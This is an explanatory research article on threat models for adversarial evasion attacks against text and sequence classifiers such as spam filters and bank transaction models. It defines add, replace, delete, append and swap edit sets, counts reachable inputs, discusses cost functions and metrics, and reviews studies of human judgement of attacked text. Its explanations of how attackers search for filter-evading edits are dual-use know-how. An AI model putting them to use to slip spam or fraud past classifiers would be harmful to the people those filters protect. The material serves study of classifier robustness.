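# Masking operations as a threat model: add, replace and delete edits in attacks on text and sequence classifiers

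## What does it mean to limit an attacker to certain edits?

A sequence classifier is a model that assigns an ordered list of units to one of a fixed number of classes. Spam filters do this with the words of a message. Some banks classify a client's sequence of card payments, for example to estimate whether the client will repay a loan. An adversarial attack on a sequence classifier is a deliberate change to the input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The change is usually small enough that a person would still put the input in its original class. Such attacks predate deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites early work by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek, who demonstrated attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters in 2004.

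An attacker can rarely change everything. A bank client, for example, can add a purchase to the bank's records but cannot delete an old one, whereas the author of a message chooses every word. Researchers therefore list the kinds of change they allow the attacker to make, called the edit set. A claim that two changes are enough to fool a classifier means little without knowing the edit set.

The units in the list are tokens. In text, a token may be a character, a word or a piece of a word. In bank data, it is one coded payment. *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example 4814_1030_3. The first number is the merchant category code (MCC), which records the kind of business paid. The second is the type of transaction, and the last digit ranks the amount from 0 (the cheapest tenth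 of purchases) to 9 (the most expensive tenth).

What counts as one edit depends on the choice of token. If tokens are characters, turning "free" into "fr3e" takes one edit and turning it into "gratis" takes five. If tokens are words, each change takes one edit. In the bank coding, moving a payment up one step on the amount scale is one edit, and so is changing it to a payment to a different kind of shop. The attacker's tokens can also differ from the model's. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) defines edits by how the attacker splits the text (at spaces, in the experiments) and treats the model's internal tokenization separately. One edited word may therefore change several of the model's tokens.

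### The four choices in a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. For attacks by editing, it specifies the attacker's goal, level of knowledge, edit set and budget.

The attacker's goal here is always to make a trained model that is already in use give a wrong answer, by changing only the input. NIST calls this evasion, as opposed to poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) points out that the two are the same when there are only two classes.

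An attacker's knowledge of the target model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals. A black-box attacker has none, but can often submit inputs and see the answers, sometimes with the model's confidence scores. An attacker who cannot inspect the target can also train a substitute model, attack it with white-box methods, and submit the result to the real target. This often works, and several papers that NIST cites attribute the transfer to overlap between different models' decision boundaries.

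Papers sometimes use these labels more loosely than the definitions allow. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) describes its attack on bank models as black-box, but the attacker trains the substitute model on a separate part of the data set that also supplied the target's training data. By NIST's definitions, that is closer to a grey-box attack, which covers everything between white-box and black-box.

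The edit set and the budget together determine the reachable set, which is all the sequences the attacker can produce from a given input. The budget is usually a maximum number of edits. Papers are often not explicit enough about the edit set. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which proposes a detector for attacked text, clearly states the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge, but it describes the edits as word-level synonym substitution and lists example attacks. One of these, BAE, also has a version that inserts words. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) is more explicit. It covers models that score texts, for example to rank search results, and separates attacks that make local edits to the existing text (inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing characters or words) from attacks that only inject new text.

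The way a message is delivered can rule out some edits. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tests spam filters for text messages against a list of attacks, one of which uses invisible control characters to make a phone display text in reverse order. Because these characters do not survive delivery over the phone network, the study leaves the attack out of its real-world threat model but keeps it in the list for comparison with earlier work.

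The attacker's search method does not belong in a threat model. Roth and colleagues, building on a framework by Morris and colleagues, divide an attack into a goal, a set of transformations, a search method and a set of constraints. The transformations are the edit set, and a budget is one possible constraint. The search method is how the attacker looks for a good sequence among the reachable ones, and a cleverer attacker may have a better method under the same threat model. Even if a search finds nothing, the reachable set may still contain a sequence that the model gets wrong.

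### Five edits on a sentence and on a card statement

Five operations cover most of the edits attackers make. Add inserts a token anywhere in the sequence, Append inserts one only at the end, Replace substitutes a different token for an existing one, Delete removes a token, and Swap exchanges the positions of two tokens. The examples below apply each operation once to a five-word film review and once to a list of four card payments.

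| Operation | Film review | Card payments |
|---|---|---|
| (original) | a slow but lovely film | groceries, fuel, pharmacy, cinema |
| Add | a slow but truly lovely film | groceries, bookshop, fuel, pharmacy, cinema |
| Append | a slow but lovely film overall | groceries, fuel, pharmacy, cinema, bookshop |
| Replace | a slow but pleasant film | groceries, bookshop, pharmacy, cinema |
| Delete | a slow lovely film | groceries, fuel, cinema |
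| Swap | a lovely but slow film | pharmacy, fuel, groceries, cinema |

Someone writing a review can make all five edits, but a bank client can directly make only the Append edit to a card statement, by paying for something at a bookshop. The Add in the table would need a payment with an earlier date, and the other three would need someone to rewrite the bank's records. Fursov and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a person trying to raise a credit score can only add transactions. Their 2021 paper narrows this to additions at the end in most cases.

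The Swap in the film review keeps every word, yet most readers would take "a lovely but slow film" as less favorable than the original. An edit that looks minor can change the meaning, and the definitions below don't account for this.

### Two meanings of "mask"

The word "mask" has two senses in this literature, and they are easy to mix up.

In one sense, masking means corrupting a sequence by editing it. In their 2020 paper, Fursov and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct sequences from copies they had damaged by swapping two random tokens, deleting a token, replacing a token with any other, or inserting one. They call these masking techniques. They also give the model a list of the "masking operations" it may use, such as {AddToken, Replace, Delete}, or {AddToken} alone for bank transactions. A masking operation in this sense is an edit, which need not hide anything, and a set of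 masking operations is an edit set.

In the other, more common sense, a mask is a blank. A masked language model, of which BERT is the best known, is trained to predict hidden tokens from their context. An attacker who wants to replace "lovely" blanks it out, runs the model on "a slow but ___ film", and tries the most probable fillers one by one. Roth and colleagues consider these candidates better than those from a synonym list because they fit the surrounding words and are seldom rare words that would look suspicious. However, the model is large and slow, and the attacker cannot reuse its suggestions from one document to the next.

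An attack's use of a masked language model doesn't determine which edits it can make, because the blank that the model fills can go anywhere. Filling a blank over an existing token is a Replace edit, and filling one between two tokens is an Add. Some of the attacks in the 2021 bank paper put blanks after the last payment and fill them with plausible purchases, which is Append. Attackers also blank out tokens one at a time only to measure how much the classifier's answer depends on each.

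### A distance over the permitted edits

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, give a definition that makes all this exact. Let $x$ be a sequence of tokens from some vocabulary and $f$ the classifier. Let $o$ be the set of permitted operations, a subset of {del, ins, sub}, which are Delete, Add and Replace in the terms used here. Then

$$\mathrm{dist}_o(x \to x') = \text{the least number of edits from } o \text{ that turn } x \text{ into } x',$$

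and the reachable set with a budget of $r$ edits is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$:

$$B_r(x; o) = \{\,x' : \mathrm{dist}_o(x \to x') \le r\,\}.$$

If no series of permitted edits turns $x$ into $x'$, one can treat the distance as infinite. Suppose the classifier is right about $x$ and the edits don't change the true class. Then an attack can succeed exactly when the ball contains some $x'$ with $f(x') \ne f(x)$. A certificate is a proof, for one input, that the ball contains no such $x'$.

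The arrow in the notation matters because this distance can depend on direction. If an attacker can only add, the distance from "groceries, fuel" to "groceries, fuel, pharmacy" is 1, but the distance back is infinite because adding can't remove "pharmacy". If the attacker can only delete, the two distances swap. Direction also matters for any other set of edits that includes Add or Delete but not both. For example, {ins, sub} can lengthen a text but never shorten it. A true metric gives the same distance in both directions, which is why Huang and colleagues warn that their distance is not always one.

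Papers differ in the direction of the edits they consider, which matters when comparing them. In *CERT-ED*, $x$ is the text the classifier receives, and the ball around it consists of the possible originals that someone could have turned *into* $x$. In *AdaptDel*, the ball consists of the texts that an attacker could make *out of* $x$. If all three operations are allowed, the two balls are identical. If only Add is allowed, then apart from $x$ itself, the *CERT-ED* ball contains only shorter texts and the *AdaptDel* ball only longer ones.

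The list {del, ins, sub} does not include Append or Swap. Append is Add restricted to the end of the sequence, so a ball for Add contains everything an appending attacker can reach, and much more. Swap combines edits, since exchanging two different tokens always takes two edits from the full set, such as two Replaces.

When $o$ contains all three operations and each counts as 1, the distance in tokens is the word error rate, or WER. The normalised form divides by the length of the longer sequence:

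$$\mathrm{WER}_{norm}(x, x') = \frac{\mathrm{WER}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}.$$

For the film review above, the Add and the Append each have a WER of 1 and a normalised WER of 1/6, or about 0.17. The normalised WER is 1/5 for the Replace and the Delete, and 2/5 for the Swap. Normalised WER penalises insertions slightly less than the other edits because they lengthen the sequence, and the WER is divided by that length.

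WER measures the difference between two texts, so it can understate the number of edits a restricted attacker needed. An attacker who may add and delete words but not replace them needs two edits to change "lovely" to "pleasant" in a sentence, but the WER between the original and edited sentences is still 1.

### What each edit set can reach

An attacker limited to Add can insert new tokens but must keep all the original ones in order, so the original text is a subsequence of every text the attacker can reach. The number of edits is the difference in length between the two texts. The attacker can outweigh or dilute the evidence that counted against the original input, and can change its context, but cannot remove it.

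An attacker limited to deletions can produce only subsequences of the original. Even with an unlimited edit budget, a sequence of length $n$ yields at most $2^n$ results, because each token is either kept or deleted.

An attacker who can only replace words cannot change the length of a text, but can turn it into any other text of the same length if the budget covers every position. The result may have no words in common with the original. The distance between the two texts is the number of positions at which they differ, known as the Hamming distance.

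An attacker who can use Add and Replace can produce any text at least as long as the original, and one who can use Delete and Replace can produce any text no longer than the original. Huang and colleagues use {ins, sub} as their example of an attacker who cannot delete. Replacement can sometimes get around that limit. Roth and colleagues mention an attack whose candidate replacements include the padding token, which only fills empty space, and the token for unknown words. If the classifier ignores such a token, replacing a word with it has the same effect as deleting the word.

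An attacker who can Add and Delete but not Replace can still turn any text into any other, because a Replace is the same as an insertion followed by a deletion. *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls* (Pi and Zhang, 2025) uses this fact in a proof. Any text the attacker could reach in $r$ edits with all three operations therefore takes at most $2r$ edits with Add and Delete alone. The exact distance between $x$ and $x'$ under these two operations is $|x| + |x'| - 2L$, where $L$ is the length of their longest common subsequence, since the attacker deletes the parts of $x$ outside that subsequence and then inserts the missing parts of $x'$.

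Some of the coding literature defines Levenshtein distance without Replace. *On the size distribution of the fixed-length Levenshtein balls with radius one* (2022) uses only deletions and insertions, whereas most work on text attacks also includes replacements. Changing a single word therefore gives a distance of 2 under the first definition and 1 under the second.

The effect of removing one operation from the full set depends on which one is removed. Without Add, the attacker can't reach any text longer than the original, and without Delete, any shorter one. Without Replace, the attacker can still reach every text with at most twice the edit budget, so ruling out only Replace restricts the attacker no more than halving the budget would.

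The remaining two operations are narrow. Append reaches only texts that begin with the entire original. Swap reaches only rearrangements of it.

Limiting an attacker to certain edits does not ensure that the edited text keeps its meaning. An attacker who can only add words can turn "a good film" into "not a good film", and a classifier that then changes its answer has made no mistake. Attacks on text therefore come with further constraints, such as requiring a replacement to be a synonym or the same part of speech. *AdaptDel* acknowledges in its limitations section that edit distance is a stand-in, based on form alone, for attacks that preserve meaning. Such constraints are harder to define for bank records because, as Fursov and colleagues note, the idea of similar meaning is much less developed for payment histories than for sentences.

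### Counting the options

Allowing fewer kinds of edits reduces the number of sequences an attacker can reach, and for single edits we can count by how much. Let $n$ be the length of the sequence and $q$ the number of different tokens in the vocabulary. For example, one of the bank data sets in the 2021 paper has an average sequence length of $n = 86$ payments and $q = 187$ different codes.

| Operation | Results of one edit | With n = 86, q = 187 | Results of exactly four edits |
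|---|---|---|---|
| Add | n(q − 1) + q | 16,183 | about 3.1 million billion |
| Replace | n(q − 1) | 15,996 | about 2.5 million billion |
| Append | q | 187 | about 1.2 billion |
| Delete | at most n | at most 86 | at most 2.1 million |

In a sequence of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $q$, an attacker can replace one token in $n(q - 1)$ ways, because each position can take $q - 1$ other tokens. The attacker can append one token in $q$ ways.

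An add edit inserts one of $q$ tokens into one of $n + 1$ gaps (before each token, and after the last), which gives $87 \times 187 = 16{,}269$ combinations. Inserting a second "fuel" just before an existing "fuel" gives the same list as inserting it just after. There is one such duplicate for each of the 86 original tokens, which leaves 16,183 distinct lists.

This agrees with a much older result. Vladimir Levenshtein worked in the 1960s on codes for channels that lose symbols or slip in extra ones, and for such codes one has to know how many different words a given word can turn into. *On the size distribution of the fixed-length Levenshtein balls with radius one* credits his 1966 paper with the formula for $t$ insertions,

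$$\sum_{i=0}^{t} \binom{n+t}{i}(q-1)^i,$$

of which Pi and Zhang give a new proof. For $t = 1$ it comes to $1 + (n+1)(q-1)$, or $1 + 87 \times 186 = 16{,}183$.

The formula uses nothing about the original sequence except its length. To see why, we can go through any longer sequence that contains the original and mark the earliest place where each original token occurs in turn. Every unmarked token before the last mark can be anything except the next original token, which leaves $q - 1$ choices whatever that token is. Tokens after the last mark can be anything. The count is therefore the same for a client who buys groceries 86 times in a row as for one who makes 86 purchases without repeating any.

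Deletion is different because the number of distinct results depends on the sequence, and in particular on its runs, as *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter* (2022) stresses. A run is an unbroken stretch of identical tokens, and deleting any one token in it gives the same result as deleting another. The number of distinct results of a single deletion is therefore exactly the number of runs, which also follows from a more general formula in *On the Fixed-Length-Burst Levenshtein Ball with Unit Radius* (2025). For example, the sequence "groceries, groceries, groceries, fuel" has four payments but only two possible results. The figure of 86 in the table is therefore a maximum, and a client with repetitive habits has far fewer possible results.

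The counts in the four-edit column depend on whether the attacker can choose positions, tokens or both. With four Replaces, the attacker chooses both. There are about 2.1 million ways to pick 4 positions out of 86, and about 1.2 billion ways to fill them with different tokens. Append allows only a choice of tokens, and Delete only a choice of positions. Add allows both, so its count is in the same range as Replace's.

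When an attacker can combine operations, the reachable sequences are harder to count because their number again depends on the original sequence. Pi and Zhang prove a lower bound on this number, which a sequence of one repeated token attains. In the bank example, an attacker who makes one Add and at most one Replace can reach at least 129 million different sequences.

Ordinary text has a far larger vocabulary, so the same number of edits can produce many more texts. Huang and colleagues worked with news items averaging about 38 words. With all three operations permitted, their certificates had a median radius of two edits and covered a median of at least 4.5 trillion texts. A method limited to Replace, also with a median radius of two, covered 1.8 trillion. Permitting the other two operations therefore multiplied the number by about 2.5, a small increase on this scale. A restriction greatly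 reduces the number of possible texts only when it removes the attacker's choice of where to edit or which token to use.

### Fewer options do not mean a safe model

An attacker who can use all the operations can reach every input that an attacker limited to some of them can reach with the same budget. Limiting the operations therefore never helps an attacker who searches perfectly.

Real attackers do not search perfectly, and a small set of possible edits helps them because they can try every one. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks succeed with a fairly small number of queries to the target, typically under 1,000. An attacker who appends one payment to the bank record can try all 187 possibilities within that number. Four payments have 1.2 billion combinations, but the attacker can choose the best first payment, keep it, then choose the best second one, and so on, which takes $4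 \times 187 = 748$ trials. The same procedure with Replace takes almost 64,000. Stepwise choice can miss the best combination, but an attacker needs only one sequence that works. The 2021 bank paper includes a similar stepwise attack, except that it draws its candidates from a language model.

The counts measure the size of the search, which shrinks with a smaller edit set. We can't tell from them whether attacks will fail, because that depends on which inputs the model gets wrong. Suppose a crude filter marks any message containing the word "lottery" as spam. An attacker who can only delete words gets past it with one edit per occurrence, but one who can only add words never does, however many they add, because "lottery" stays in the message. Another crude filter might mark a message as spam when more than a tenth of its words are on a blacklist. An attacker who can only add words can always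 get past this one by adding harmless words until the share drops below the limit. In both cases, Add has at least 188 times as many one-edit options as Delete for a sequence the size of the bank record.

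## How is the cost of an edit measured?

The edit distances defined above treat every permitted edit as equally expensive and every other edit as impossible. Many attackers face something in between. A spammer can delete the product's name from an advertisement, for example, but the advertisement then sells less. To describe such an attacker, let $c_o$ be the cost of operation $o$ and $n_o$ the number of times the attacker uses it. The attacker's problem is then

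$$\min \sum_o c_o\, n_o \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ne f(x),$$

where $x'$ is the sequence that results from the edits. Setting every cost to 1 gives ordinary edit distance, and an infinite cost forbids an operation. An edit set is therefore a price list with only two prices, 1 and infinity.

The costs assigned to different edits can change which attack is best. Suppose a spam filter blocks any message with more than 40% of its words on a blacklist of "win", "free", "cash" and "now". It blocks "win free cash now at our shop", which has four listed words out of seven. The attacker can use Add and Delete but not Replace. Two deletions are enough, since "win cash at our shop" has two listed words out of five, which is exactly 40%. Three additions also work, since "win free cash now at our shop on Main Street" has four out of ten. One deletion and one addition leave three out of seven,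 which is still above 40%, so a mixed attack needs a second addition.

| Attack | Add costs 1, Delete costs 1 | Add costs 1, Delete costs 2 | Add costs 1, Delete is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Deletes | **2** | 4 | infinite |
| One Delete, two Adds | 3 | 4 | infinite |
| Three Adds | 3 | **3** | **3** |

Raising the cost of Delete to twice that of Add changes the lowest-cost attack from two deletions to three additions. The switch happens when Delete costs 1.5 times as much as Add. Above that ratio, forbidding Delete has no effect on this attacker, who has already stopped using it.

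By the same reasoning, a Replace never has to cost an attacker with all three operations more than one Add plus one Delete, which together have the same effect.

### Price lists for spammers

The idea of giving each edit a cost comes from research on spam filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assigns a cost to each change to a message and adds the costs up. The attacker looks for the lowest-cost change that gets the message past the filter, and makes it only if it costs less than the attacker gains by getting through, so the gain sets the budget. One of the paper's theorems assumes that each change costs either one unit or infinity.

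In one set of spam-filtering experiments, the spammer's gain was set at 20, and an edit cost 1 per added word, 0.1 per added character, or 1 per word replaced by a synonym. The test data included 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. With one setting of the penalty for blocking real mail, a standard filter missed 94 of these before any attack. It missed all 481 when the spammer added words at the per-word cost, 477 when the cost was per character, and 408 when the spammer could only use synonyms. A filter that anticipated the spammer's best move missed 93, 94 and 164 under the same three attacks. The synonym test also represented the messages differently, so its results are not directly comparable with those for added text.

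Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, made the cost function the measure of an attacker's success. They start from $x^a$, the message the spammer would most like to send, and charge for each departure from it:

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|.$$

In their spam experiments, $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, and $a_i$ is the cost of changing $x_i$. They expect changing the product's name to cost more than changing most other words. The "minimal adversarial cost" is the lowest cost of any message that the filter lets through.

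This function can express the example above. The attacker can only delete words that are in the ideal message and can only add words that are not, so assigning a cost of 2 to words in that message and 1 to all others makes Delete cost twice as much as Add. The function can also give different words different costs under the same operation. But it has no term for word order, so it cannot distinguish Append from Add or assign a cost to Swap.

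Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter, whereas Lowd and Meek assumed that the spammer has to learn about it by sending test messages. Lowd and Meek proved that, when the filter is linear and all edits have the same cost, the spammer can find a message that evades it at no more than twice the minimum cost, using a number of test messages that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

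They then attacked filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against one type of filter, an attacker who chose from a 23,000-word dictionary changed a median of 23 words and used a median of 261,000 queries. An attacker limited to the 1,000 most common words used only about 25,000 queries but changed 34 words. The attacker could therefore use fewer queries by changing more words, or change fewer words by using more queries. These medians exclude the 16% of runs against this type of filter in which the attacker never found a starting point.

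### What the attacker pays in

The most common measure is the number of edits, which is the word error rate (WER) if the tokens are words. The choice of token affects which attack seems to need fewer edits. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures attacks on a news classifier in characters. The paper's own attack, Charmer, edits single characters and succeeded on 98.5% of texts with an average of 3.7 character edits. TextFooler, which replaces whole words with synonyms, succeeded on 79% with an average of 53. Counting edits in words would narrow the gap between these averages.

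Queries to the target model are easy to count, and they matter because the model's owner may notice or charge for them. *Q-FAKER* (2025) presents an attack that sends no queries to its target.

Damage to meaning is much harder to measure. Most researchers use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and compute the cosine similarity between the lists for the original and edited texts. A value near 1 means the encoder places the two texts close together. Others ask people to rate whether the edited text keeps the original meaning. *Q-FAKER* uses a language model instead of human raters to pick the better of two attacked texts for naturalness, meaning and grammar.

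There are several measures of the risk of detection. One is perplexity, which Fursov and colleagues define in their 2021 bank paper as

$$PP(x) = P(x_1, \dots, x_n)^{-1/n},$$

where $P$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the whole sequence. A perplexity of 10 means that the model found the tokens about as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely options. Unusual sequences have higher values. A more direct measure is to train a detector on real and attacked sequences and see how often it is right. In the 2021 paper, such a detector was right more than 96% of the time about attacks that appended payments.

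An attack that makes few edits can still produce implausible text. In 2020 experiments on news headlines, Fursov and colleagues compared HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to choose the most damaging replacement, with a random walk through a model's internal representation of the text. HotFlip made fewer edits, with a normalised word error rate (WER) of 0.22 compared with 0.70 for the random walk. But the random walk's headlines were more plausible, with a log perplexity of 5.21 compared with 6.76 for HotFlip.

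For some attackers, edits also cost money. Adding a purchase to a bank record costs the price of the purchase, and the 2021 bank paper includes a test with limits on that amount. Leaving a purchase out can also be expensive because, as Lowd and Meek point out, a credit card fraudster who forgoes a purchase to avoid suspicion loses what it would have brought in.

### Two formulas called "normalised accuracy drop"

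Researchers often want a single number that combines how often an attack succeeds with how much it changes the input. Fursov and colleagues call theirs the normalised accuracy drop (NAD), but their 2020 and 2021 papers define it differently. Both formulas give a failed attack a score of 0, weight each success by the number of edits, and average the results.

In the 2020 paper, a success has the weight

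$$\frac{L - WER}{L - 1},$$

where $L$ is the length of the longer of the two sequences. In the 2021 paper, the weight is

$$\frac{1}{WER}.$$

A success with one edit scores 1 under either formula, but the scores soon diverge.

| Edits | 2020 formula, L = 10 | 2020 formula, L = 86 | 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.988 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.965 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.222 | 0.918 | 0.125 |

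Under the 2020 formula, each further edit lowers the score by $1/(L-1)$, which is very little for a long sequence. The 2021 formula does not depend on length. Its weight can exceed the 2020 weight only when the number of edits equals the length of the longer sequence.

The choice of formula can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose one attack always fools the model with four edits to a sequence of length 86, and another fools it 30% of the time with a single edit. The 2020 formula scores them 0.965 and 0.30, and the 2021 formula scores them 0.25 and 0.30.

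An attack that always makes four edits can score at most 0.25 on the 2021 formula. In a white-box test on one of the bank data sets, Fursov and colleagues report an attack that appends exactly four payments and leaves a 0.00 share of the model's predictions unchanged, yet its NAD is only 0.25. An attack that replaces payments instead also changed practically every prediction, and its NAD is 0.70. It used 2.51 edits on average, but it could stop after one edit where one was enough, and each such case scores 1. The gap in NAD therefore reflects the first attack's fixed number of edits as well as the difference between Append and Replace.

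The two papers also average over different inputs. The 2020 formula uses only inputs that the model originally classified correctly. The 2021 formula uses all inputs and counts any changed prediction as a success, even if the original prediction was wrong. On the bank data set in this example, the model's accuracy was only 56% before the attack, which means many of the changed predictions were already wrong.

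In 2020 Fursov and colleagues wrote that NAD puts too much emphasis on WER, yet the formula they used a year later penalises extra edits more heavily in almost every case. NAD values from the two papers are therefore not comparable, and in either paper it is safer to read the success rate and the number of edits separately.

### Do people accept the edited texts?

Automatic measures of meaning and plausibility are only useful if they agree with human readers. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) checked this for two attacks that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and a genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. It proposed that a successful attack should meet up to four constraints, depending on the situation: the text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, differs from the original by only a few characters, and does not look altered.

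People rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether edits to film and business reviews preserved their meaning. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required. A grammar checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Judges who saw a mix of real and TextFooler-edited sentences classified them correctly 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One of the edits changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

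For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger study, with 378 participants and nine word-based attacks on models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Participants identified 60.3% of the attacked texts as computer-altered and found 52.4% of the altered words.

Participants also gave 28.1% of the attacked texts a different label from the original's. The attacks don't account for all of this, because participants disagreed with the official label on 11.2% of the unaltered texts. The difference, about 17 percentage points, is a better estimate of how often the attacks changed a text's correct label. In those cases, the model's new answer may have been correct.

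The damage varied widely between attacks. Participants gave the original label to 86% of TextFooler's texts, which is not significantly below the 89% for unaltered texts. For BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a masked language model to propose words, the figure was 55%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A word that fits the context can easily mean the opposite of the one it replaces. TextFooler's good result is compatible with its poor ratings from Morris and colleagues, because a review can remain positive even when its specific points have changed.

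A more recent attack shows how far automatic scores can be from human judgement. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) extended a word-replacement attack to delete words as well. They evaluated it with the BODEGA score, which combines success, semantic similarity and character similarity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Against an adversarially trained fact-checking model, the attack scored 1.00 for success, 0.84 for semantic similarity and 0.97 for character similarity.

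Human raters then judged a sample of the attacked texts, all from the fact-checking task and 96% of them aimed at that same model. Only 7% preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the masked language model's replacements caused most of the changes in meaning and that deletion contributed significantly to the nonsense. If so, Delete keeps the number of edits low but makes the text less readable. The team did not collect human ratings with deletion switched off, which would have tested this.

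Other 2025 results favour the attacker more. For *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), annotators checked 210 reading passages in which naturally occurring edits, such as copy editing, had changed a model's answer from right to wrong. People could still find the correct answer in 86% of them. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people with experience of academic writing found it hard to spot the paragraph altered by synonym replacement, even though they knew that someone had attacked the paper. One altered paragraph in a whole paper is probably harder to spot than one strange word in a short review.

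How much it matters that readers notice an edit depends on who they are. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news or phishing has to convince a person after it gets past the filter, so unnatural text is no real threat. Morris and colleagues give the counterexample of people who download an illegally shared PDF and don't mind that someone has altered it to avoid detection, even though they know it.

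### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler's edited texts were poor, so they tightened its constraints until people agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on one set of film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on business reviews. The word-similarity limit had the largest effect, and removing the grammar checker made almost no difference.

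These results raised doubts about an earlier comparison. The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack, but TextFooler also had looser constraints. Morris and colleagues therefore ran both search methods against the same model, under the same constraints, on 1,000 film reviews.

| Search method | Success, TextFooler's constraints | Queries | Success, strict constraints | Queries |
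|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.1% | 77 | 10.6% | 27 |
| Genetic attack | 95.0% | 3,226 | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic attack's search was slightly better in both cases. TextFooler's reported advantage had come from its looser constraints. But Morris and colleagues made only the constraints equal. The genetic search used more than 40 times as many queries, and the ranking might well be different under a limit of, say, 1,000 queries per text.

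Morris and colleagues ran these tests with TextAttack, a software library that builds every attack from the four parts described earlier: goal, transformations, constraints and search method. A researcher can replace one part and keep the other three.

The library's documentation advises against directly comparing the published attacks it includes, because their constraints differ. These differences also make it hard to determine which operations help an attacker most. CLARE can insert and merge words as well as replace them, and must keep the sentence similar to the original. PWWS only replaces words with synonyms, and the documentation lists no similarity constraint for it. If CLARE succeeds more often than PWWS on some model, we can't tell from that alone whether insertion is useful.

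A fair test of an operation keeps the goal, search method, constraints and budget the same and changes only the edit set. This still leaves some choices open. A rule that a new word must be the same part of speech as the old one restricts Replace but cannot apply to Add, which has no old word. A fixed budget also favours Replace if each replacement counts as one edit rather than a Delete plus an Add.

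## What happened when one attack was run under different edit sets?

The 2020 paper by Fursov and colleagues reports an experiment close to the fair test just described. The team ran one attack, CASCADA, against one news classifier, allowing it to use every operation, only Add, only Replace or only Swap. The classifier's accuracy fell by about the same amount each time, but the restricted attacks changed the headlines more. However, because of how CASCADA works, it may not have kept to these edit sets.

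### A generator that receives the edit set

CASCADA generates a whole new sequence instead of editing the original token by token. It does this with an encoder-decoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a sequence $x$ into a list of numbers $z = E(x)$, called its encoding, and the decoder turns an encoding back into a sequence $D(z)$. Both are LSTMs, an older type of network that reads or writes one token at a time.

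The team trained this pair to reconstruct the original sequences from the randomly damaged copies described earlier. This training needs no class labels, so an attacker can do it with any collection of similar sequences. It also makes the decoder a kind of language model, since it has to produce tokens that are plausible for the data.

The network also takes the edit set $m$ (for example, {AddToken} for a bank client) as a second input. In principle, one trained generator can then work for attackers who can make different kinds of edits.

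Even without an attack, the generator's decoder changes some of the text it copies, especially in news headlines. The team measured its copies with BLEU, which scores how many short runs of words two texts share and gives 1 for identical texts. The copies scored 0.82 and 0.86 on two sets of bank transactions but only 0.65 on headlines.

### Searching among encodings

An attacker would like to use gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input most lowers the classifier's score. Tokens don't allow small changes, because there is nothing between "fuel" and "pharmacy". An encoding does, since it consists of ordinary numbers. CASCADA therefore starts from the encoding $z_0$ of the original sequence and looks for

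$$z' = \arg\min_z \; C_s(z) + \lambda\, WER_{deep}(z, z_0).$$

Here $C_s(z)$ is a substitute classifier's score for the class under attack, and $WER_{deep}$ estimates how far the decoded sequence will be from the original. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to staying close to the original and less to fooling the classifier.

The estimate is needed because true edit distance has no useful gradient. It stays constant while the encoding changes slightly, then jumps when the decoder picks a different token. Fursov and colleagues replaced it with Deep Levenshtein, a neural network that predicts the normalised word error rate (WER) from two encodings. They trained it on about 2 million pairs of sequences. Many pairs contained a sequence and a damaged copy, and others contained two unrelated sequences so that the training data also included large distances.

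The prediction is rough. The team gives an average error of 0.15, and a separate breakdown puts it at 0.20 for headlines, where the quantity being predicted only runs from 0 to 1. The printed formula also seems to contain a slip:

$$WER_{deep}(z, z') = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\cos(M(z), M(z')) + 1\right),$$

where $M$ is the trained network. Two identical sequences have a cosine of 1, so the formula gives them a distance of 1, the largest possible value, when it should be 0. With a minus sign before the cosine, the formula would behave as a distance. The network could hardly have reached an average error of 0.15 on nearly identical pairs otherwise, so the mistake is probably in the paper and not in the experiment.

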